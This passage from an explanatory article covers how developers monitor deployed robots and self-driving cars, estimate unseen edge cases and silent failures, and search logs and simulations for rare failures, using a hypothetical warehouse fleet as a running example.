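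Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping and restarting a run saves time. Even a detector that caught every failure could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the restarts took more time than they saved. Every failure in the study was a timeout, so stopping early saved time but prevented no damage. A warehouse that handles glass could accept many more false alarms, because stopping early there could prevent breakage. Developers can calculate their own break-even rate from ordinary logs, but they need to know how long the wrongly interrupted runs would have taken if left alone. They therefore first have to run the monitor for a while without acting on its alarms.

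Nobody can restore a real warehouse to an earlier state, so some developers use a world model to predict what would have happened under a different action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, using 186 simulated driving cases in which they could also run the alternative and see its true outcome. In a typical case, a car emerges from a side street just after the point where the alternative begins. A prediction scored 0 if it missed the event and 1 if it matched the true outcome. Two world models that received only the earlier footage and the new action scored between 0.24 and 0.38, because the footage gave no sign of the approaching car. Adding footage of what actually happened next raised the scores to between 0.64 and 0.70.

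The tests covered one second of driving, and other vehicles did not react during it. Even so, they suggest that a robot should keep recording after it stops. If the camera shows the shrink-wrap continuing to tear, that is evidence that the jars were about to fall.

The developer can also find out whether alarms were correct by ignoring some of them. When a robot is carrying paper towels with nobody nearby, the guardrail could let it continue after a random tenth of alarms. With 300 such alarms a day, engineers would see what happens without an intervention about 30 times. They would learn little about glass jars from these results, and the developer could not ethically run the same experiment with people in reach.

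### What a total number of errors conceals

Even with correct labels, an assessor can draw the wrong conclusion from a log that lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad imagine a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed failures. A less detailed log would show four errors but not their types.

Let *p* be the probability of a false alarm on any one decision and *q* the probability of a missed failure. The assessor wants to show that *p* + *q* is below some limit. The probability of the detailed log is proportional to

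*p*²*q*²(1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>49,996</sup>,

and that of the less detailed log to

(*p* + *q*)<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>49,996</sup>.

The second expression depends only on the total, so it doesn't distinguish a monitor that stops too often from one that misses failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference, even with its worst-case prior, may not make up for the missing detail. Salako and Muhammad show that it can give a dangerously optimistic answer because it is conservative only about the data it receives.

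A simplified example shows why. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a monitor is good, meaning that it makes one error in a million decisions and misses a failure once in a billion. The alternative is a bad monitor that misses a failure once in 10,000 decisions. After 100,000 correct decisions, the monitor makes one error. If the log does not record the type of error, the assessor can be 99.9% confident that the monitor is good. If the log shows a missed failure, the assessor can be only 64% confident, because a good monitor would almost never make that mistake.

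Salako and Muhammad's own scenario has a much stricter target. The assessor begins with 90% confidence that the monitor makes no more than about one error in nine billion decisions, and needs 95% confidence in the final claim. If the monitor makes no errors, both kinds of log support the same claim. But suppose it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. To regain 95% confidence with the detailed log, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as the assessor would calculate from the less detailed log.

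That figure assumes that the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of error. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the total, no number of correct decisions is enough.

If the monitor on each warehouse robot made ten decisions a second, the fleet would make 72 million a day. It would need about 380 years to reach 10 trillion, but with the less detailed log, 140 days would appear to be enough. The targets are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive them from accident rates, so the ratio between the two durations is more informative than either duration alone.

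When the error types are unknown, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. Two unlabelled errors could be two false alarms, two missed failures, or one of each. Using the lowest makes the estimate cautious again but may leave very little confidence, so it is usually better to record the types from the start.

The analysis does not allow for wrong labels, and it applies only until the software or the operating conditions change. It also treats decisions as independent, although ten decisions in one second about the same jar are nearly the same decision. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about independence, a very long clean record eventually lowered the assessor's confidence, because a long run of easy conditions could also explain the record.

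### Failures that leave no alarm

A *silent failure* is a failure that raises no alarm, but Or uses the term more broadly, for any action a guardrail authorizes that is invalid or lacks sufficient evidence, even if no harm follows.

Silent failures seem to be common. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that 19 of 36 verifiable public AI incidents raised no alert, and that people discovered those 19 through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out undiscovered incidents. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one software agent system, acknowledges that its collection contains only failures that someone eventually noticed.

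Random sampling avoids this problem. Engineers choose tasks at random from those that raised no alarm, and reviewers check what happened in each. In the warehouse, about 18,900 tasks a day raise no alarm, and ten of these are silent failures. Reviewing 400 tasks a day for 14 days, or 5,600 in total, should find about three of the failures. From three cases, engineers could estimate only roughly that there are between 2 and 30 silent failures a day.

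It is still precise enough to detect a serious decline in the monitor that wouldn't be clear from the number of alarms. If an update cut the detection rate from 90% to 45%, the reviewers would find about 16 silent failures in two weeks instead of three.

The reviews have to cover varied tasks. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests a detector of faulty work by software agents, reports no false positives in 207 checks. If the checks were independent, the true false-positive rate would be below 1.4%. But many of the checks concerned the same material, so the paper gives upper limits of 4% or about 11%, depending on how it groups them. Similarly, 400 recordings of one robot moving identical boxes would reveal little about how the other 99 robots handle jars.

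Reviewers also make mistakes. Silent failures occur in about one in 1,900 of these tasks, so reviewers who wrongly reject one good task in 1,000 would report more false failures than real ones. A second reviewer should check every reported failure. Neither reviewer will notice a hazard that the recording does not capture, such as the smell of ammonia, so someone also needs to inspect a random sample of shelves in person.

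### What practitioners lack

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the discussions with a review of 87 papers. Practitioners lacked agreed standards for monitoring methods, performance baselines, thresholds for action, and reliable labels to compare outputs with. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

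Other obstacles were a shortage of qualified staff and cost, especially when people have to review the results. The work focuses on generative AI and does not measure how common each problem is, but robot developers will recognise most of them. A random sample taken before an update would give the warehouse a baseline. The developer could also decide in advance who reviews an anomaly, how quickly, and who may stop the fleet.

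Rao and colleagues also report that logs are often scattered across many machines, which makes them hard to combine. With robots, engineers also have to match clocks. If the clocks in an arm and a ceiling camera differ by a tenth of a second, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s will appear 12 cm from its true position in the combined record. Some outcomes become known only much later. A customer may find a cracked jar a week after delivery, and the complaint is useful as evidence only if someone can trace the jar to the robot, task and version that handled it.

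### Storage, bandwidth and privacy

Salako and Muhammad accept that logging the full input to every decision may not be feasible. They point to a large US trial of connected vehicles that continuously recorded sensor data ten times a second, with synchronized video that analysts reviewed later. Suppose each warehouse robot has four cameras that each produce five megabits of compressed video a second. The fleet would generate 18 terabytes a day, or about 250 terabytes during the life of one version. Sending all the video live from 100 moving robots would take two gigabits a second.

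It is better to keep recordings of every task with an alarm and a random sample of the rest. Keeping only the tasks with alarms would save storage, but it would delete the evidence of every failure that didn't trigger one. Sampling slightly more than 2% of tasks would supply the 400 without alarms for review. Together with the tasks that had alarms, they would take up about 1.3 terabytes a day. The robots can hold everything else for a few days in case of a complaint, and upload recordings while they charge.

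Privacy problems are harder to solve with engineering. A home robot's cameras may record children, medicines, letters and visitors who never agreed to be recorded, and a robotaxi records everyone it passes. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that timestamps and activity details can identify people even without names. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, which is a problem when reliability claims depend on detailed logs.

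Blurring faces before storage protects passers-by, but it may hide whether a pedestrian had seen the car. It also changes the images, so a new software version tested on the blurred recording is not responding to the original scene. Processing the video on the robot and sending only labels also protects passers-by, but outsiders can't check the labels against what happened.

Asking households for permission is fairer, but it makes the sample less random. Families who agree to share recordings may have tidier homes or fewer small children than those who refuse, and their robots may fail less often. When families refuse, a developer could ask them to allow an occasional inspection or answer a short survey instead, and compare the failure rates of the two groups.

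## What an edge case is and how many remain unseen

Alarms and random reviews give the warehouse's engineers a list of failures. Some are repeats of a known problem, and others are the first sign of a new one. Fixing the known problems can make the robots much safer if most future failures will be repeats, but will achieve little if most will be new.

To estimate how many edge cases remain unseen, the engineers need an exact definition. A type of situation is an edge case for a given version and given operating conditions if

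- it makes up a very small share of the tasks,
- the fleet does enough tasks to meet it anyway, and
- the version fails or nearly fails when it does.

The second condition comes from Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, who judge rarity relative to a full-scale fleet. If a type of situation occurs once in 100,000 tasks, one warehouse robot would meet it about every 500 days, but the fleet would meet it every five days. Nobody has set a general threshold for "rare". Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, explain that the threshold depends on the system's abilities, its operating conditions and the developer's safety goals.

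Engineers often use neighbouring terms as if they meant the same thing.

| Term | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Something unusual, whether or not it causes trouble | A party balloon on the ceiling |
| Corner case | Several ordinary factors at once | A heavy case, a dim aisle and a worn gripper |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm from the system's behaviour | Bleach shelved under leaking ammonia |
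| Bug | A defect in the system itself | Code that reads pounds as kilograms |

The balloon is not an edge case because no robot has to deal with it. The corner case is an edge case only if a robot that can handle each factor separately fails when they are combined. A bug is part of the system, while an edge case is a situation that exposes a weakness in it. If the code misreads weights only when a label is torn, torn labels are an edge case. Code that misreads every weight makes the robots fail all day in ordinary situations.

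### An update changes the list

Suppose the next version grips cases from the top and no longer drops shrink-wrapped jars. The jars stop being an edge case, but open-topped cartons, which the old side grip handled well, become one. The list of edge cases can also change while the software stays the same. If every supplier switches to shrink-wrap, a version that drops shrink-wrapped jars has a common failure instead of an edge case. Koopman, Kane and Black add that a change of place or season can leave a different set of cases unresolved.

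The same disturbance can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. *When and How Severely* (2026) measured how much sensor noise a driving VLA tolerates in six scenarios. A single noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them. Each entry in a list of edge cases should therefore name the situation as well as the disturbance, such as "blurred camera while lifting glass".

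### A school bus, a burning car and a dinosaur

Robotaxis have repeatedly had trouble with school buses. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many such failures are not edge cases because the situations are relatively common. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, disagrees. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents, however common it is on the road. He objects to companies that use the term to excuse an embarrassing failure.

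His definition directs attention to the training data, but it also counts every mistake made without an equipment defect as an edge case, so the term no longer separates rare failures from common ones. The distinction matters for testing because ordinary test drives should reveal trouble with a stopped school bus, and a developer who misses it has a different problem from one who misses a rare event. By the definition above, mishandling a stopped school bus is a common failure. Mishandling a rare variant, such as a bus whose stop sign has jammed halfway, could still be an edge case.

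Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an opposite example, a vehicle on fire beside lanes that are physically clear. A vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini can recognise the danger and prompt the self-driving car to turn around or take another route. If the model does this reliably, the burning vehicle is only an outlier for that version of the system, but this classification is provisional because Waymo gives no success rate.

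A person in a costume is harder to classify as an edge case. Waymo (2026) includes a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex among the simulated scenes from its world model, but this is an edge case only if the car doesn't treat the dinosaur as a pedestrian. If it doesn't, the average rate over a year is misleading, because most of the year's costumes may appear on Halloween. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that such clusters undermine a common argument for fixing problems as they arise, namely that few losses will occur between the first failure and the fix. The whole fleet could encounter the problem that evening, before anyone has started on a fix.

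### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The car industry's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification has a gap or the system performs too poorly. Its scope includes machine learning. ISO calls either weakness a *functional insufficiency*, and a *triggering condition* is the feature of a situation that turns it into dangerous behaviour. In the warehouse, the policy's weak grip is the insufficiency and the shrink-wrap is the triggering condition. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic and software faults.

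ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) follows one scenario through this table. A simulated layout that makes a robot's navigation break a safety limit starts in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 once engineers have analysed it, and to Area 1 once they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If an updated version fails in a scenario from Area 1 and nobody has retested that scenario, it returns to Area 3.

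Developers must also show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires field monitoring too, which can include checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. Both duties require estimating the risk from situations that nobody has yet seen.

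### Why fixing cases one by one may not be enough

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if many types, each very rare, together make up a large share of the total. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used two imaginary cars to show how a heavy tail would affect testing. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developer tests it for a billion miles, sees about 1,000 surprises, and fixes every type that appears.

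| | Car with 100 types | Car with 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average sightings of each type in testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of types found | Nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

With *K* equally common types, testing leaves a share e<sup>−1,000/*K*</sup> of the original risk. This share is 0.005% for the first car, which gives the 22 billion miles, and 99% for the second. The two cars have the same failure rate before the fixes, so a developer cannot tell from the rate alone which one it has.

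The second car is a problem for ISO 21448's method of moving scenarios out of Area 3. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that, with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios could cost too much, even if the developer has dealt with all the known ones. Whether real driving resembles the second car's situation is an empirical question, and Koopman's slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Real types also vary in frequency, so fixing the common ones will usually bring large gains at first, and the difficulty starts when only the rare ones are left.

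### When many rare cases have one cause

The best reply is that the number of situations matters less than the number of causes. If the second car's 100,000 types came from 100 weaknesses, and fixing each weakness eliminated every type it caused, the car would improve as quickly as the first. For example, Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Better training data could fix the problem for raincoats, safety vests and yellow dresses alike, even though they might look like three edge cases.

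A model with broad general knowledge might also handle a situation that its developer never considered. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher says the company's fleet often encounters situations a human driver would never meet in a lifetime. The researcher suggests foundation models, which learn from very broad data, as one solution because they generalize. Koopman accepted part of this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), writing that it would help to generalize from road data to whole classes of unusual situations.

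These examples show that one repair can cover many cases, but they don't show how often this happens. Koopman now also doubts that retraining reliably fixes even the case it was aimed at, and cites Waymo's continuing trouble with school buses. He speculates that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from models trained end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions.

Others argue that a long tail is tolerable. A commenter on the forum post *What's hard about long tails* points out that big technology companies write buggy software and fix problems as they come up. The response is that their software is still full of bugs and does not need to be highly reliable. A warehouse could fix problems as they come up if the only risk were dropped paper towels, but not if cases of glass could fall on a worker.

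### Estimating what is still unseen

Failure records contain a clue about which car a developer has. The first car's surprises keep repeating, while almost every surprise in the second is the only one of its type. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this clue into a number. If engineers sort *n* failures into types, and *f*<sub>1</sub> of the types appear exactly once, then

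chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

We can see why by removing each failure from the record in turn and checking whether its type appears among the rest. The type is missing only if it appeared once, so *f*<sub>1</sub> of the *n* failures count as new. Each removal imitates the arrival of one more failure after *n* − 1 others, so *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* estimates the probability that the next failure will be of a new type. This calculation doesn't require assumptions about how many types exist or how common each one is.

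In the improved warehouse, the monitor catches 90 failures a day, or 1,260 over a version's 14 days. Suppose engineers confirm and sort them all and find 38 types that appeared only once. The estimate is then 38/1,260, or about 3%. If another 20 types appeared twice, its standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points.

The same 3% is also the estimated share of detected failures that would remain if engineers fixed every known type and changed nothing else. Detected failures would fall from 90 a day to about 2.7. The estimate would be close to zero for Koopman's first car and about 99% for his second.

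Even 2.7 failures a day could be too many. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that the bar for carmakers is closer to 99.997% than 99.9%. To meet that bar, the warehouse could have at most 0.6 failures a day in its 20,000 tasks.

The average can also hide a heavy tail among the failures that matter most. Suppose five of the 1,260 failures endangered a person, each in a different way. The estimate for those five alone is 5/5, or 100%. Five failures are too few for a precise figure, but nothing in them suggests that dangerous failures have begun to repeat.

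Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to software testing, counting types of program behaviour where ecologists count species. He ran an automatic testing tool on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias. The tool based its new inputs partly on earlier results, which breaks the assumption of independent sampling, but the bias shrank as testing continued. Robots that handle whatever a supplier sends break the assumption differently, because the goods change with the season. If the 14 days fall in June, the record contains no Christmas packaging, and the 3% does not account for it.

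### How the types are drawn

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one type of failure. If the engineers use only "dropped", "misplaced" and "stuck", every type will appear many times and the estimate will be zero. If they record the product, shelf and minute of each failure, nearly every failure will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They measure the share of situations that belong to types with too few examples. They sorted 1,533 recordings into 14 activities, then divided the activities by sensor tilt to get 44 types, and by both tilt and movement intensity to get 78. The share rose each time, although the recordings were the same. Their calculations use observed frequencies, which give a never-seen type a probability of zero, so the results illustrate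 the effect of finer categories but do not test the Good–Turing estimate.

For the warehouse, two failures should belong to the same type if one repair would probably fix both. This connects the estimate to shared causes, but engineers have to guess which repairs will generalize. They should write down the sorting rule before they count, and have two people sort a sample separately. They also need a rule for failures with two causes, such as shrink-wrap in a dim aisle, because the simple formula puts each failure in exactly one type.

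### Silent failures and new versions

The estimate covers only detected failures. The warehouse's monitor misses about 140 failures in the same 14 days, and counting detected failures such as slipping jars doesn't show how many robots have shelved bleach under ammonia. If the monitor is worse at recognising unfamiliar failures than familiar ones, the true share of new types is higher than 3%. The engineers could improve the estimate by adding the silent failures that reviewers find, but they would have to account for reviewers seeing only about 2% of the tasks without alarms.

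The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. The warehouse's 3% is a forecast for more days with the old version, but the developer replaces that version on the day the engineers finish counting. If the new version drops open-topped cartons, the 3% does not cover that type of failure, because the old version did not drop them.

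## How edge cases are found, and why it is hard

The warehouse's engineers can use the estimate of unseen failure types to judge roughly how much is missing from their list, but not what is missing. To find what is missing, they can search the logs for rare situations or change a simulated scene until the policy fails. The logs contain only situations the robots have already encountered. A simulator can create new ones, but some of the failures it produces could never happen in a warehouse.

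### Mining the logs

The simplest method is a *trigger*, a rule that saves a recording when something measurable happens, such as hard braking, an operator taking over or a monitor raising an alarm. Triggers need few resources and work well for sudden events, such as a case of jars hitting the floor.

Engineers can also run a second model over the recordings and save the moments when it would have acted differently from the policy. This can expose a bad decision that happened to end well. It won't help when both models make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same data.

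Once engineers have one failure, they can search for others like it. A neural network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes, and the search returns the recordings closest to the known failure. But two similar views can require different turns from a wheeled robot, as Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) show in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. They therefore group recordings by the robot's movement as well as by the image.

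*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo mined its driving logs for a public dataset. The team wrote rules to find difficult situations, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or a vehicle cutting across the car's path. The rules use automatically generated labels, including the position and predicted path of other road users. The team also used Google's Gemini model to search the database for some rare objects. From 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original mileage.

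That is about 2,100 miles of difficult driving, and the car may have handled all of it well. The 30% also does not measure what the search missed. If one in 1,000 of the discarded miles contained a rare situation, the search missed about 6,400 such miles, three times as many as it found.

### Asking for a scene in words

Engineers can also search recordings for a situation by describing it in words. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tests this with 10,000 written queries about 1,000 driving recordings, each 15 to 20 seconds long. About 2,000 of the queries describe events that do not occur in the recording being searched, so the test also measures false matches.

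The paper's best method, RefProg, starts with software that tracks every car, cyclist and pedestrian in three dimensions. A language model then translates a query, such as "cars accelerating while changing lanes", into a short program built from ready-made functions, in this case "accelerating" and "changing lanes". The program returns the cars and times for which both functions are true.

Davidson and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of matching moments that a method finds and the share of other moments that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. RefProg scored 74.6%, and 80.7% when given perfect tracks, so perfect tracking removed only about a quarter of its error. It had no functions for weather or lighting, so it could not answer questions about them. When the team used a language model to write queries and programs for the dataset, the model often reversed relationships,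 confusing a bicycle in front of a car with a car in front of a bicycle.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, tried to repair such mistakes. Their system runs each program on real recordings, summarises the output and uses the language model to correct the program. This makes it easy to spot a program that returns pedestrians when the query was for trucks. They also added functions that use a vision-language model to check weather, traffic lights and other visual details. In their own tests, better functions raised balanced accuracy from 67.5% to 74.6%, and the repair step added another 1.4 points. The full system scored 77.2% in the 2026 RefAV competition, the best result on this measure, compared with 68.1% for RefProg, according to Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026), *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*.

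A score of 77% is still low for rare events. If 0.03% of the moments in a log match the query, a method that correctly classifies about 77% of both matching and non-matching moments will return about 1,000 wrong moments for every right one. Most of the warehouse monitor's alarms are false for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues also consider their method too slow for real applications. The 1,000 recordings cover only about 4.2 hours of driving, while the warehouse robots together work 2,000 hours a day.

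### Searching for failures in simulation

A search algorithm starts with numbers that describe a scene, such as the positions of objects, the angle of a lamp or the shape of a bottle. It creates a batch of scenes, runs the policy in each, keeps those in which the policy did worst, varies them and repeats. Engineers do not need to know how the policy works to run the search.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for object shapes that robots cannot handle. The software moves some points on a 3D model of an object and holds others still, so the object bends or bulges but remains plausible. Across 22 household objects, the worst shapes reduced a grasping policy's success rate by an average of 76% relative to the originals. The team then 3D-printed four shapes and tested them with real robot arms.

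| Object | Real trials per shape | Success with original shape | Success with changed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first shape | 40 | 90% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second shape | 40 | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% |

All four shapes made the real robots fail much more often, as the simulator had predicted. For the two plugs, it predicted success rates of 25% and 45%, close to the real ones. But four rigid objects are a small sample, and Goel and colleagues warn that simulated results may not transfer as well for other tasks and objects.

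Their experiment also does not show how many real failures the simulator would miss. Sohail and colleagues measured this with a wheeled robot that steers by camera. They added small patches of noise to its images and tested 120 patterns both in simulation and on the real robot. The simulator predicted 61 failures, and 58 of them happened on the real robot. Of the 59 patterns the simulator predicted to be harmless, 28 made the real robot fail. An engineer could therefore trust this simulator's predictions of failure much more than its passes.

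An ordinary object such as a mirror can create an edge case, without unusual shapes or noise. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) tested the vision-language-action (VLA) model π0.5 on a real robot arm, with 40 trials in each condition. The model succeeded in 77.5% of trials without mirrors, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. A warehouse whose robots work on polished steel packing tables should probably run a similar test.

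Building a simulated scene takes time, so some teams edit or generate images instead. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) used an image-editing model to alter a robot's camera images, then predicted how the policy would perform under those conditions without setting them up physically. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) generated video of what would happen as the robot acted. To look for dangerous behaviour, the team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. A language model kept only the scenes where avoiding the danger required both the image and the request. The team then recreated examples of the unsafe behaviour with real objects.

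### Turning found failures into a failure rate

Mining and search both favour unusual situations, so the share of failures among the cases they find doesn't measure how often the system fails in normal work. *Importance sampling* corrects this bias if engineers know how much more often they tested each situation than it normally occurs. DNV, a company that assesses the safety of industrial systems, explains the method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The mathematics comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* by Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026).

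Let *μ*<sub>n</sub>(*θ*) be the probability of situation *θ* in normal operation and *μ*<sub>p</sub>(*θ*) its probability in the test. Each test result receives the weight

*w*(*θ*) = *μ*<sub>n</sub>(*θ*)/*μ*<sub>p</sub>(*θ*).

Engineers add up the weights of the failures and divide by the total number of tests.

Suppose that 1% of the warehouse's tasks involve shrink-wrapped jars in a dim aisle. A version fails on 20% of these and never on anything else, so its true failure rate is 0.2%. In 1,000 simulated tasks with the normal mix, engineers would expect only ten tasks with jars in a dim aisle, and two failures. If they make half of the 1,000 tasks dim-aisle jars instead, they can expect 100 failures. The raw failure rate of 10% is 50 times too high, but each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The corrected estimate is

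100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%.

Its standard error is about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the normal mix. The engineers would need about 55,000 tests with the normal mix to match that precision.

Each ordinary task has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so one unexpected failure among them would nearly double the estimate. If the engineers had tested only jars, they would have missed that failure. DNV recommends a *defensive mixture*, which takes a share *α* of the tests from the suspected danger zone and the rest from normal operation. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − *α*).

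Dietrich and colleagues used a *Gaussian process* to find the danger zone. This is a statistical model that predicts the results of untried tests and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method selects most new tests near the boundary between success and failure. They tried it on two simulated systems and calculated an upper bound on each system's failure rate.

In the first example, a car had to brake behind another, and the true failure rate was 0.845%. With importance sampling, running ten times as many tests brought the bound about ten times closer to the true rate, compared with about three times closer for ordinary sampling. In the second example, a drone had to stay within a range of heights. After a million tests, importance sampling gave a bound of 1.38% and ordinary sampling gave 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%. The gain was small in absolute terms, and the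 model of the danger zone missed some failures.

These bounds hold only if the simulator is realistic and the engineers know how often each situation occurs, as DNV acknowledges. If jars in dim aisles make up 3% of the warehouse's tasks instead of the assumed 1%, the true failure rate is 0.6%, and more simulated tests would not reveal the mistake.

Engineers can use the same weighting on logs, as long as they choose some recordings at random. If the warehouse's reviewers check every task with an alarm and a random 400 of the roughly 18,900 without one, each failure they find among those 400 counts as about 47 failures. Engineers cannot weight a case this way if one of them just happened to notice it, because nobody knows how likely it was to be noticed.

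### Failures that look like successes

Triggers miss failures that cause no sudden change. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gives the examples of a peg that stops just short of its hole and a gripper that appears closed but never touches the object. A possible remedy is to have a vision-language model watch every recording, so the paper tests 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources.

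The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. Models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on contact. Newer models may do better, but no model can judge contact that the camera did not capture. The tested models tended to classify unclear attempts as successes, and more reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the video to the place where the outcome was visible improved the best model by about two points.

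Other measurements can help. To collect failures in simulation, *RoboVerify* (2026) used software to check the recorded states of the objects and the gripper, and people then confirmed each failure. A simulator provides the exact position of everything, but a warehouse would need extra sensors to get even part of that information.

### 90 hours of review a day

At five minutes each, the warehouse's 1,085 daily alarms would take 90 hours to review, or more than 11 eight-hour shifts. Suppose a model classifies 77% of both real and false alarms correctly, and the alarms it labels false are discarded before review. It would keep 69 of the 90 real failures and 229 of the 995 false alarms. Reviewing those 298 alarms would take 25 hours, but the engineers would miss 21 real failures a day. Many of the 21 would probably involve subtle contact, so the engineers would keep missing the same kinds of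 failure unless they also checked a random sample of the discarded alarms.

*nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving, used a model to score recordings for difficulty, and experts reviewed only those that scored at least five. They accepted 81.7% of them. The filter saved the experts a lot of work, since 44.3% of the original candidates showed normal driving. As with Waymo's 30%, the acceptance rate does not show how many useful recordings were filtered out.

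Waymo has automated more of the work. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an AI critic that examines millions of miles of driving each week so that engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases, but gives no error rate for it. The company also uses feedback from riders, who may notice bad driving that didn't set off a trigger.

Human reviewers also disagree. If two reviewers of the warehouse's alarms are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, they will disagree on 9.5% of the alarms, or 103 a day, which is more than the number of real failures. Having two people review every alarm would double the 90 hours, so it makes more sense for a second person to check only a random sample and every alarm that the first reviewer considers serious.

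Written rules may reduce disagreement between reviewers. Xu and colleagues' reviewers start each possible path for the car at ten points, then subtract two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. But when a path has several faults, reviewers may choose to subtract more, so two people following the same rules can give different scores. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their benchmark and replaced any attempt with a wrong or ambiguous label. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but warehouse operators still have to decide whether an ambiguous failure was dangerous.

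### Many copies of one failure

A collection of edge cases can be large without being varied. Roadwork makes up a large share of nuReasoning's final 20,000 clips, and only 0.4% of the clips have one of the two highest difficulty scores. A search algorithm that looks only for high failure rates can have a similar problem. If moving a lamp to the left makes a policy fail, the algorithm may return hundreds of scenes with the lamp slightly further left.

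Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, designed a search called Q-DEG that rewards variety. It divides scenes among 10,000 cells according to the activity inside the policy when the task begins. The algorithm tries to maximise

the sum, over all cells, of the highest failure rate found in each cell.

A second scene in the same cell adds to the total only if the policy fails more often in it than in the first. In simulated tests with three VLAs, Q-DEG found more varied scenes than a search for high failure rates alone. However, the cells depend only on how the task begins, so a case whose wrapping tears halfway through would be in the same cell as one whose wrapping stays intact, if the two looked alike at the start.

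Engineers can group similar recordings from the logs and review a few at random from each group. This would work well if a harmless new wrapping caused thousands of alarms in a day. Reviewing only one recording per group would be risky, because a real failure with the same wrapping could be among the recordings they skipped.

### Simulated failures that could never happen

A search may make a policy fail by creating a task that no robot could do. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) contains 8,000 simulated cases in which something changes during a task. All of them passed automatic checks that objects were stable, visible and in valid positions. The paper acknowledges that these checks do not show whether the scenes look natural or the tasks are still possible, and its human review was incomplete.

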